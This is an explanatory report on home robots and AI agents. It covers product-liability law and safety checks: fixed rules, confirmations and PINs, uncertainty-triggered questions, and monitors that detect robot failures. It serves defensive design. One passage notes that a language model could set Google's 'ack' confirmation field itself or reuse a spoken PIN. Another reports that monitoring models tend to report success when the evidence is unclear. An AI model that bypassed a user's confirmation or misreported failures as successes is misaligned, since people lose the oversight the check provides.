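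The regulation also requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. Machines of this kind must record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, so that national authorities can check whether the machine complies.

The regulation excludes ordinary road vehicles and many household electrical appliances that come under other EU laws. A humanoid working in a warehouse is clearly a machine under these rules, but a similar robot sold only for housework may be harder to classify. Where the regulation applies, it also affects compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

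### Claims in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and there is no federal equivalent of the EU directive. A lawyer writing on Mondaq describes three main claims that a person injured by a home robot can make.

| Claim | What the injured person argues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The whole product line is unreasonably dangerous | A car lets a vague voice command turn off its headlights at speed |
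| Manufacturing defect | This unit differs from its design | A robot kicks because of a faulty motion sensor |
| Failure to warn | The company didn't explain a danger | A show robot comes without a minimum distance for spectators |

The Xinjiang kick couldn't support a claim for a manufacturing defect if the robot worked as intended. The family would have to claim that the design or warnings were defective, or sue the organisers for letting a child stand so close. Many US states require plaintiffs claiming a design defect to show a safer alternative that the company could reasonably have used. In the headlight case, the restrictions in Tesla's and Xiaomi's cars would be good examples of such an alternative. Lynk & Co's own update would be less useful, because US federal courts don't accept a later fix as proof of a defect. The EU directive similarly doesn't treat a better version as sufficient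 proof.

The lawyer argues that design claims become difficult when a robot keeps learning after the sale, because its design is no longer fixed. This is a serious problem if each robot changes separately in its owner's home. If the manufacturer instead sends the same update to every robot, the design is the version that was running at the time of the accident. Either way, the injured person needs the software version, the sensor data and the robot's log of its decisions, and the lawyer expects long disputes over access to them.

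Failure to warn may be the easiest of the three claims to bring. The manufacturer should warn buyers that a robot may misinterpret commands or fail to distinguish a child from an adult. According to the lawyer, the home robot NEO from 1X Technologies does 60–70% of its work autonomously, and a remote human operator with a VR headset helps with the rest. This complicates a claim, because the AI model, the hardware or the operator could have caused a harmful movement.

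Claiming for lost files is harder in the United States than under the EU directive. Many states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so someone in Gupta's position would probably have to rely on the contract, and software licences usually limit the company's liability. The EU directive doesn't let companies exclude their liability by contract.

In practice, an insurer often pays. After a Starship delivery robot knocked over a pedestrian at Arizona State University, a company employee wanted to offer her its insurance details and "promo codes", according to the police report in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. When a robot injures someone in a private home, it may be less clear which policy applies. The lawyer on Mondaq says a homeowner's policy might cover a visitor's injury, but adds that manufacturers'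 policies are often not written for products that change after the sale, and that most cyber policies exclude physical injury.

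## Checks before an action runs

Lynk & Co's update after the headlight crash added a fixed rule that blocks a dangerous command without asking the driver. Other checks require a "yes" or a PIN from the user, or have the user choose between possible actions when the agent is unsure.

### Fixed rules

The simplest rule compares each command with a list of the device's functions, arguments and permitted ranges, as the simulator in *SMH-Bench* does. Suppose that an oven has one heating function, which requires a mode and a temperature between 50°C and 250°C:

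| Command | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| `oven.start(mode="bake", temperature=200)` | Passes |
| `oven.start(mode="bake", temperature=2000)` | Fails: out of range |
| `oven.start(mode="bake")` | Fails: no temperature |
| `oven.defrost()` | Fails: no such function |

This check would stop the invalid commands in HomeBench, but only if the list is accurate. Amazon's *Smart Home Add-on Certification Overview* therefore requires add-ons for Alexa to declare each device's capabilities correctly and to handle every command they declare. An incomplete declaration can make the check too lenient. For example, the maker of an alarm system can declare which modes the system supports, such as "away" or "night", but if the maker omits this field, Alexa treats the system as supporting every mode.

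Some checks also depend on the current state of the home. If a window is open, an alarm system can refuse to arm and return a list of the open sensors. Alexa then offers to arm it anyway.

A command to heat the oven to 200°C passes the check in the table even if nobody is at home. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small programming language for rules about valid but unsafe commands. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (conditions that must all be true) and an enforcement step (what the software then does). A rule for the oven could look like this:

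```
rule @oven_in_empty_home
trigger
    turn_on
check
    is_oven
    !someone_is_home
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the software cancels any command to turn on the oven while the home is empty. People who preheat the oven on their way home could replace `stop` with `user_inspection`, which asks them to approve the command. A rule can also make the model re-examine its plan, or run a different action chosen in advance.

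The conditions are ordinary program functions that someone has to write. If `someone_is_home` relies on a motion sensor, the rule may also cancel dinner when someone is home but sitting still.

Wang and colleagues tested such rules on a household agent. They gave it dangerous instructions, such as pouring a mug of water onto a laptop, and safe ones, such as pouring the water onto a houseplant. The table shows the percentage of instructions that the agent carried out.

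| Type of instruction | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking or dropping things | 78.57 | 0 |
| Damaging property | 68.75 | 0 |
| Causing a fire hazard | 28.57 | 0 |
| Causing an electric shock | 15 | 0 |
| Safe | 58.62 | 54.26 |

The rate was also zero with rules for the other six types of hazard, although for one of those types it had been zero without rules too. With the rules, however, the agent completed about 7% fewer safe tasks.

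These zeros are good evidence that rules stop hazards someone foresaw, but not that a dozen rules would make a home safe. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 rules by hand for 250 dangerous cases, many of which follow the same pattern. A single rule about pouring, which covers 96 of them, lists things that can safely get wet and blocks pouring onto anything else. The rule protects a laptop that isn't on the list, but it also blocks watering a houseplant that isn't on the list, and errors like that may explain some of the lost safe tasks.

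Few households will write rules in code, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write them from plain safety guidelines. It's unclear how well this worked, because the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of dangerous cases that o1's rules stopped and as their precision (the share of blocked cases that were dangerous). It also reports a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that about three in ten dangerous cases got through.

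Given a vague guideline about pouring liquids, o1 wrote a rule that banned pouring altogether. Its rule against putting unsuitable objects on a hot stove allowed a kettle full of wine. In a separate test with self-driving cars, its rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, so stopping isn't always the safe response.

Fixed rules add almost no delay. Checking the conditions took 1.11 milliseconds on average, while the household agent's whole run took 9.82 seconds.

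The main weakness of rule-based checks is that they miss valid commands sent to the wrong device, such as turning off the bedroom light instead of the kitchen light. No sensible rule would forbid that command, because on most evenings someone wants the bedroom light off.

Conditions in *AgentSpec* can use the user's original words, so a rule could compare the room in the request with the room of the chosen device. Such a rule would have stopped the agent that adjusted the dehumidifier in the study room when the user had named the store room. It wouldn't help with "turn off the light" in a room with two lamps, or if speech recognition had turned "kitchen" into "bedroom".

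### Confirmation and PINs

Only the user knows which lamp they meant, so the most direct check is to ask them. Google's *Secondary User Verification* offers device makers two checks, a yes-or-no question and a PIN. It requires a PIN for unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, operating a door, garage, gate or window, switching a camera on or off, and restarting a router. It advises against using a yes-or-no question alone for security devices.

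Locking a door doesn't require a PIN. This makes sense because locking a door by mistake is a nuisance, but unlocking it by mistake may let in someone who will still be inside after it's locked again.

Google requires checks mainly for security-related devices, and not for ovens or heaters, though device makers can add a check to any other device. Whether a check is required also depends on how the maker classifies the device, so a garage door opener that connects to the platform as a plain switch would fall outside the PIN requirement for garages.

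When Google's platform sends an unlock command without a PIN, the lock maker's software replies with the status ERROR and the code `challengeNeeded`. The assistant then asks the user for the PIN and resends the command with it. An agent that treats every ERROR as a failure would report that the door won't unlock, even though the command only needs a PIN.

Alexa's voice unlocking is off until the user enables it in the app. According to Consumer Reports, the user then has to speak a PIN every time, and three wrong attempts disable the feature. Disarming an alarm by voice is also optional. If the user sets up a new voice code for it, Alexa sends the command to the alarm company's software only after verifying the code. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires a PIN or a one-time password before a voice command can unlock the doors.

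It is safer for ordinary software outside the model to ask the user for confirmation or a PIN and attach the answer. In Google's format, a "yes" is the field `"ack": true`. If a language model wrote these messages itself, it could fill in that field without asking the user. It would be very unlikely to guess a PIN, but it could reuse one the user had spoken earlier if the transcript was still in its context.

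A PIN protects well against an unrequested action, because a voice on the television may say "yes" but won't know the code. It protects less well against the assistant choosing the wrong device. In Google's sample dialogue, the user asks the assistant to unlock the door, and the assistant asks for the security code without naming a door. If the assistant has picked the front door when the user meant the back door, the correct PIN will still unlock the front door.

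A yes-or-no question can be just as uninformative. In another of Google's samples, the user asks to dim the living-room light, and the assistant asks whether they are sure without mentioning that it will set the brightness to 12. A third sample is better because it gives the user something to check. The user asks to switch the air conditioner to heating, and the assistant's question includes the temperature, 28 degrees, which the user hadn't mentioned.

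### Approving without reading

Confirmation works only if people pay attention to the question, and they are less likely to do so the more questions they get. Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation of 30 commands a day and has misunderstood one in 100. The user then answers 99 needless questions for every useful one, which comes up about once every three days. Someone who has learned to say "yes" before the question ends will probably approve the misunderstood command too. If the assistant asks only before unlocking a door, the user is more likely to listen.

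The experiments on rules and on robots that ask for help don't measure how often ordinary users approve actions without reading them. In one test of *AgentSpec* on a coding agent, for example, the rules flagged 333 programs as risky, and the researchers played the user themselves and allowed 58 of them to run.

Wang and colleagues report that they analysed every case, but they allowed all the flagged programs in four categories of risk and none in the others. The programs in each category may have been very similar, or the reviewers may have judged the type of program more than its details. Researchers examining code for a paper are also likely to be far more careful than a user who is busy with something else.

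### Asking for help when unsure

An agent could ask fewer questions by asking only when it is unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called KnowNo, which several later projects build on.

In the paper's main example, a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring letters is fairer than scoring whole sentences, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.

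The scores alone aren't a reliable guide to when the robot should ask, because language models are often overconfident. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose that the permitted error rate ε is 15% and that there are *n* = 99 past requests for which someone has recorded the right answer. For each one, the software takes the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtracts it from 1. A high result means that the model considered the right answer unlikely. The software then sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and picks one by its rank:

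```
rank = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up
     = 100 × 0.85
     = 85
```

If the 85th smallest result is 0.80, every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 passes. If the model gives 0.52 to the plastic bowl, 0.33 to the metal bowl and less than 0.10 to each of the other options, both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one the user wants. If the model instead gives 0.88 to the plastic bowl, only that option passes, and the robot goes ahead.

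If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 85 of those places, it is no larger than the 85th smallest old result, so the right option passes. The right option therefore has at least an 85% chance of passing, however poor the model's own probabilities are.

Lower error rates require more examples. With 99 examples and a 1% error rate, the formula uses the 99th result, which is the largest. At 0.5%, it needs a 100th result, which doesn't exist, so every option has to pass and the robot asks every time.

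### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the options that pass will include the right one at least 85% of the time. Success also depends on the user choosing correctly and the robot carrying out the action, both of which KnowNo assumes. In a test with a real kitchen robot, the plan was right in 87% of cases, but the robot completed the task in only 76%.

The 85% is also an average over all requests, so the robot may do better with cups and worse with bowls. The long-run rate also depends on which examples were sampled, and with a given set of 99 it could easily be 80% or 90%. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, chosen so that the target holds with 99% probability. Labelling the examples took them 1.5 to 4 hours.

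The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of cases and acted alone in 33%. Its plan was wrong in 13% of all cases. If all of those errors happened when it acted alone, it was wrong in 39% of those cases (13/33). The real share may be lower, because the robot sometimes asks without offering the right option, which also counts as an error, but the user can then stop it. An error rate of 15% across all cases therefore doesn't mean that the robot is right 85% of the time when it acts alone.

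The guarantee also weakens when the home differs from the one that supplied the examples. If the owner collected them in a kitchen with three mugs and then moves to one with twelve, the 85% may no longer hold. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman (2026) writes that such guarantees "collapse" when conditions change, and proposes generating artificial examples for the new ones. That paper is about planning safe movements, but the statistical problem is the same. A software update that changes the model's probabilities also requires a new threshold.

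### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a set total. The table shows results from real robots, in percent.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Cases with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
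| | Combined probability | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| | Never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Sorting food in several steps | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| | Combined probability | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| | Never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |

The questions clearly helped, but many were unnecessary. In the kitchen, the robot that never asked planned correctly in 62% of cases, so only about 38% needed a question. KnowNo asked in 67%, which means at least 29% of all cases involved a needless question. Research cited in *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) found that clarifications make up about 11% of exchanges in which one person gives another instructions. KnowNo's rate isn't fully comparable with the human one, because Ren and colleagues deliberately made many of their instructions ambiguous.

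A weaker model also has to ask for help more often to achieve the same success rate. GPT-3.5 produced the right plan in 87% of kitchen cases but needed help in 86%. Tasks with several steps can similarly lead to more requests for help. KnowNo rates each past task by the step at which the model was least confident in the right answer, so one difficult step can lower the threshold for every step.

KnowNo did much worse on *AmbiK*, a set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. In one pair, the robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. A good method should ask only about the second version. With four older models, KnowNo and two related methods mostly either asked about every task or asked about none. They were also usually less accurate than a method without conformal prediction, in which the model labels its own answer "certain"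 or "uncertain".

This is compatible with the guarantee, which limits how often the right option is missing on average but doesn't ensure that the robot asks at the right moments.

Some questions aren't worth asking even when the model is uncertain, and a probability threshold can't separate them from the ones that are. For example, Ivanova and colleagues want the robot to ask which mug to use, because that is a matter of taste, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

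### Newer versions

Several projects since 2025 try to reduce the number of questions or make them more useful. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model to keep wrong options below a threshold, which models don't normally learn to do, whereas KnowNo uses the model as it is. The training adds a penalty whenever the right action and the strongest wrong one both pass the threshold. Planners trained this way asked for help less often than planners with ordinary training, including in tests with a real robot in unfamiliar settings.

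*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model compares these descriptions with the request and can also choose "none of the above". If a movement is the only option that passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

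In one example, the user wants a block put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, but all ten candidate movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that scored the descriptions of these movements directly would confidently pick that hole. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. If the model assumes a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 10%, which may be enough to make the robot ask the user.

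When a request to put a cup in one of two bins was ambiguous, choosing between predicted movements raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. Asking questions added another 15 points, and learning from corrections added 15 more. With only 20 trials, each gain amounts to three more successes, so the results are encouraging but uncertain.

The wording of the question matters too. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) argue in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* that questions that are hard to answer lead to wrong answers and more questions. Their robot asks about the visible feature, such as colour or shape, that best separates the candidates. With two red and two blue mugs on the table, asking about colour rules out half of them. Asking for a mug's model number might identify it with one question, but few people would know the number.

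Overconfidence remains a problem in late 2026. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate how well they understand vague commands and often produce something very different from what the user wanted. Its method asks targeted questions first. In a small study, users preferred results closer to their intentions, but the method has not yet controlled a moving robot.

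### Choosing a check

The table compares the checks. The delays for questions are rough estimates.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Delay | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Impossible commands and foreseen hazards | A valid command to the wrong lamp | About a millisecond | None, unless a rule asks for approval |
| Yes-or-no question | A wrong device or setting, if the question names it | Errors that the user approves out of habit | A few seconds | Every protected command |
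| PIN | Commands from anyone without the code | A wrong device, if the question doesn't name it | A few seconds | Every protected command |
| KnowNo | Requests that the model finds ambiguous | Confident mistakes | Extra model calls, plus the user's answer | 67% of cases in the kitchen test |

An agent deciding whether to ask the user a question should consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. A simple rule is to ask when the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the inconvenience of answering. Suppose answering takes the user 5 seconds. If choosing the wrong lamp wastes 10 seconds, the agent should ask only when it is more likely than not to be wrong. If a mistake with the oven is as bad as losing an hour, the agent should ask whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 720 (5/3,600).

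KnowNo applies the same threshold to the lamp and the oven. Ovens could have a separate, stricter threshold, but an error rate of 1 in 720 would require at least 719 past examples of oven commands. It is easier for the agent to ask the user to confirm every oven command, with the temperature in the question.

Asking the user to confirm an action also covers a case that KnowNo can't. If speech recognition turns "fan" into "oven", the request is clear and the model has no reason to be unsure, but a question that names the oven gives the user a chance to object.

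A household can combine these checks. The fixed rules can check every command, since they need very little computation. The agent can ask about lamps only when it is unsure, and require a PIN for the front door however confident it is. But if the command is right and the mug slips from the robot's gripper, only a check during the movement will help.

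## Detecting a robot's mistake while it moves

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot in a loop. It receives camera images, the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints, and generates a short block of movements. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, generates blocks of 50 movements lasting 20 milliseconds each, so a block covers one second. The robot usually carries out about half of the block before the model receives new images and generates the next one.

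Nothing in this loop produces an error message when a grasp misses. An oven can reject an impossible temperature, but a movement is only a list of targets for the joints and the gripper. If the gripper closes beside a mug, the arm still reaches its targets, so the control software reports no error. The next image shows an empty gripper, but the model was trained to produce the next movement, not to judge the last one. In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, two simulated robots missed an object and still went on to the placing step. The robot in *LIBERO-PRO* similarly grasped the air where a bottle used to be.

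A position sensor can detect when a gripper has closed completely, which probably means it is empty. A weak grip is harder to detect. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) found that a robot with only cameras often discovered a bad grasp when it lifted its hand and the object stayed behind. With touch sensors, the robot detected weak or uneven contact and adjusted its grip before lifting.

### Acting on an old view

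The world keeps changing while the model computes. If a robot makes 50 movements a second and its model needs 100 milliseconds to compute, the model acts on a view five movements old. A hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 5 centimetres in that time, which is enough to miss the handle of a mug. Larger models take longer. A version of OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed still needed 321 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, during which the same hand would travel 16 centimetres. If the model runs on another computer, the network adds to the delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) counts computing time and network time together as one delay.

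The simplest solution is to stop the arm after each block and wait for the next one. This is slow, and the pauses make the robot move differently from the examples in its training data. The robot can instead compute the next block while the current one runs, but the two may be incompatible. For example, the old block may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two paths may steer it into the obstacle.

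Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, address this with real-time chunking. The method starts computing early and makes the new block continue the old one. In their diagram, a block has 16 movements and the computation takes as long as four of them:

```
movements 1–4     copied from the old block, because the arm will have
                  made them before the new block is ready
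movements 5–11    guided by the old block, with less and less weight
movements 12–16   free
```

The model fills in the rest of the block around the fixed part, the way image software fills in a missing piece of a photograph. This requires no retraining, but it works only with models that gradually refine a whole block from random noise, as π0.5 does.

Black and colleagues tested the method by having a two-armed robot do six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time. The normal delay was about 6 movements. Adding 100 milliseconds raised it to about 11, and adding 200 milliseconds raised it to about 16.

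Real-time chunking completed as much work per minute with the added 200-millisecond delay as without it, while the robot that paused between blocks slowed steadily as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping blocks shook the arms badly enough at both added delays to trigger the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the pausing method's time, so the robot probably made fewer mistakes as well as waiting less. The advantage was clear in the match task, the only one that allowed no second attempt.

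The method doesn't give the robot a more recent camera image. It adds about 20 milliseconds of computing time, and the robot carries out the fixed movements whatever happens in front of the camera. The robot that pauses between blocks also reacts slowly. It carries out 25 movements (500 milliseconds), then waits about 90 milliseconds for the next block. If a mug slips just after the camera takes a picture, the robot takes its next picture about 0.6 seconds later and makes the first movement based on it about 0.7 seconds after the slip.

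### A failure score from inside the model

Even an up-to-date view helps only if something recognises the failure. Several research groups have therefore built monitors, which are programs that run alongside a VLA and estimate whether its attempt at a task is failing.

*SAFE* uses values that the VLA already computes. Each time the VLA generates a block, the monitor copies the values in the last layer, just before the model turns them into movements, and condenses them into one list. A small neural network converts this list into a number between 0 and 1, which the monitor adds to a running total, the failure score. (A second version uses a network with a memory instead of the total.) The network learns from recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a failed run went wrong. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to the VLA's computing time.

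The alarm threshold comes from the scores of successful runs. Conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses to decide when to ask the user, sets a limit for each point in time. If the permitted error rate is 15%, no more than 15% of successful runs should ever cross it. Here is an invented example in which the object slips during the fifth block:

| Block | Score of a successful run | Score of the failing run | Threshold |
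|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The network's output jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 when the object slips, but the total doesn't pass the threshold until one block later. Adding up the outputs prevents a single odd reading from causing an alarm, but also delays the warning.

The real-robot test used a Franka arm and π0-FAST, an earlier model from the same company as π0.5. The arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In each round of testing, the researchers left three randomly chosen tasks out of the monitor's training. They measured how often the monitor gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where random guessing would give 50%.

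On the real arm, the monitor reached 86.8% on tasks it had trained on but only 64.2% on unseen tasks. In simulation, the drop was much smaller, from 81.4% to 78.0%. In some of the simulations, failures in different tasks clearly produced similar values inside the model, which probably helped the monitor recognise failures in new tasks. Failures on the real arm were more varied and didn't form such a group.

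The threshold didn't transfer well to unseen tasks either. In three of five test settings, including the real arm, the monitor raised more false alarms on these tasks than the chosen error rate allowed, because their scores didn't resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a monitor whose limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, compared with at most 21% for earlier monitors.

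In one simulated test, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot can hardly have made a mistake by then, so SAFE's score must partly reflect how difficult the starting scene is. Such an early warning could be used to stop the robot from attempting the task, but it doesn't detect a mistake. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

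### Monitors that learn from success or watch the video

SAFE needs recordings of failures, which are hard to collect and never cover everything that can go wrong. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. It models what the camera images and joint positions look like when a task goes well, and gives a high score to anything unfamiliar.

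The monitor's best version in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successful runs it doesn't flag, so random guessing gives 50%. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy a user would get, because a user would have to choose one version in advance.

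This approach can raise false alarms because unfamiliar things are often harmless. The robot had learned to wipe up a spill with white and grey towels, and the researchers gave it a green one. In changed settings like this, most versions with the original threshold flagged many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new setting helped, but a household would have to repeat this whenever it introduced similar changes.

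A third kind of monitor is a separate model that watches the video. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds on the same recordings from a real Franka arm running π0.5. Their video monitor was a version of Robometer fine-tuned on the robot's own successes and failures. Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates how far a task has progressed. They also tested their own method, a progress probe. It estimates the robot's progress from the VLA's internal values with a single linear formula, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule.

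The table shows how often a moment after a failure got a higher score than a moment when all was well, in percent.

| Task | SAFE | FAIL-Detect | Robometer | Progress probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 60 | 47 | 63 | 87 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 80 | 94 | 56 | 80 |
| Pick up one of two stacked spoons | 60 | 79 | 88 | 81 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 72 | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 39 | 72 | 66 | 66 |
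| Pour coffee beans | 38 | 74 | 53 | 26 |
| Mean of the six tasks | 58 | 76 | 70 | 72 |

No monitor was best at everything, and the differences between them are uncertain because each task had only ten failed runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues also report different averages from those in the last row, with 73 for SAFE, 69 for FAIL-Detect, 75 for Robometer and 78 for the progress probe, which would make their own method the best on average. The progress probe's 26 for coffee beans may be a misprint for 62, since that would make its average exactly 78, but this wouldn't explain the other differences.

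On unseen tasks, the published averages do match the individual results, so the progress probe's advantage there is more credible. The probe scored 81%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect and 60% for SAFE. Robometer wasn't part of that test.

All of these monitors take time to detect failures. In simulation, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of successful runs, the best monitor had caught only 37% of the failures by the middle of the run and 77% by the end. Some of the robots had presumably not yet made their mistake by the middle.

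Checking video is also slow. Robometer took 550 milliseconds per check, enough time for 27 movements, while the progress probe took about 0.03 milliseconds. *Recova* (2026), which sends camera images to a general-purpose model during real-robot runs, took a median of 4.5 seconds per check. At 50 movements a second, the arm could make 225 movements before the result arrived.

The verdicts are also not very reliable, even when the model sees the whole recording. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on judging 2,197 finished attempts, most of them by real robots. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77% balanced accuracy. The models did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts really touch or a peg is fully inserted, no model exceeded 60%.

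When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, which is a more dangerous error for a monitor than a false alarm. More reasoning didn't correct this tendency. Cropping the image to the part that decides the outcome raised the best model's accuracy by about two points. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the models they were built from, so specialised training isn't an easy remedy. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

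The best recent results on real robots come from a monitor that also looks ahead. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, combine a camera-based detector with a second network that receives the next block of movements before the robot carries it out. This network predicts how the scene will look to the detector afterwards, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted scene is too risky. These are the balanced accuracies on a real robot running π0.5, in percent:

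| Task | SAFE | FAIL-Detect's score | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a cloth | 69 | 65 | 71 |
| Stack plates | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| Pick up cubes | 68 | 63 | 80 |

The advantage is large only for the cubes. To check that the second network uses the planned movements, Liu and colleagues replaced them in simulation with movements from another run of the same task, and the network's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The prediction adds only about 14 milliseconds. But they trained the monitor on successes and failures of the same three tasks, so its real-robot results don't show how well it would work on a new one. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) reached 73.4% on three other real tasks without failure data by tracking only relationships that matter, such as the one between the gripper and the object.

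### How many alarms are real

An accurate monitor can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that a robot fails in 5% of 1,000 runs, and that its monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are far more good runs than bad ones.

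This monitor would have a balanced accuracy of 90%, better than ReAP's average of 80%. If a monitor with 80% balanced accuracy catches 80% of failures and flags 20% of good runs, only 17% of its alarms are real. Monitors look more useful in tests because the tests usually contain many failures. If half the runs in a test failed, 90% of the first monitor's alarms would be real.

The share of alarms that are false also grows as robots improve. If the robot fails in only 1% of runs, the same monitor raises 9 real alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 8% are real. The robot's owner would soon start ignoring the monitor, just as people say yes to routine questions without listening.

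One remedy is to have a slower model check each alarm while the robot holds still. If it is right 77% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, it confirms about 35 of the 45 real alarms and 22 of the 95 false ones. The share of alarms that are real then rises from 32% to 61%, but the robot keeps moving after 10 failures that the first monitor had caught. That number could be higher, given the bias towards reporting success.

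### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot has a good response to it, and the best response depends on what the gripper is holding. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a grasping system that retries only if the gripper is empty, and otherwise stops or asks the user. This rule is sensible because retrying with a full cup in the gripper could turn a small mistake into a spill.

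*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) proposes that the arm retrace its recent movements and that the unchanged model then try again. This requires no examples of recovery. It suits a missed grasp, but retracing the arm's path doesn't put back an object that the arm knocked over. In *Recova*, the robot returns to its starting position and a person finishes the task. The system saves the person's movements as a training example, which may prevent a later failure.

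An arm bolted to a table can usually hold still safely, but a walking robot needs to come to a controlled stop. After one or two failed attempts, the robot should ask for help, because the same model in the same position is likely to repeat its mistake.

Responding to every alarm can cost more than it saves. In the first example above, suppose that stopping a failing run early saves 20 seconds, and that interrupting a good run wastes 60 seconds because the robot has to start again (both figures are invented):

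```
time saved:   45 × 20 s =   900 s
time lost:    95 × 60 s = 5,700 s
```

To break even, the monitor could flag only 15 of the 950 good runs, or 1.6%.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this calculation with data from two VLAs in simulation. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would waste more time than it saved if it flagged more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs, because each false alarm causes a needless restart. One simple monitor, set to flag about 5% of good runs, made the robot less efficient than having no monitor. But this calculation counts only time and restarts, and preventing a broken glass or a burn is worth far more than 20 seconds.

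### Failures that come too late to fix

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested whether an alarm could still have helped. They saved the simulation's state throughout each run, then restarted the robot from each saved moment many times with small random variations. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a moment from which the robot would succeed at least half the time by carrying on. When it could also use a short scripted manoeuvre (freeze, let go if necessary, pull back and resume), the number rose to 34. The other 32 contained no such moment, so an earlier alarm would not have helped without a better response, such as a person's help. In some other conditions the manoeuvre did more harm than good.

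Some physical failures are too fast for any response. An object that slips from a gripper 20 centimetres above a table lands after about 0.2 seconds:

```
t = √(2 × height / g) = √(2 × 0.2 / 9.8) ≈ 0.2 s
```

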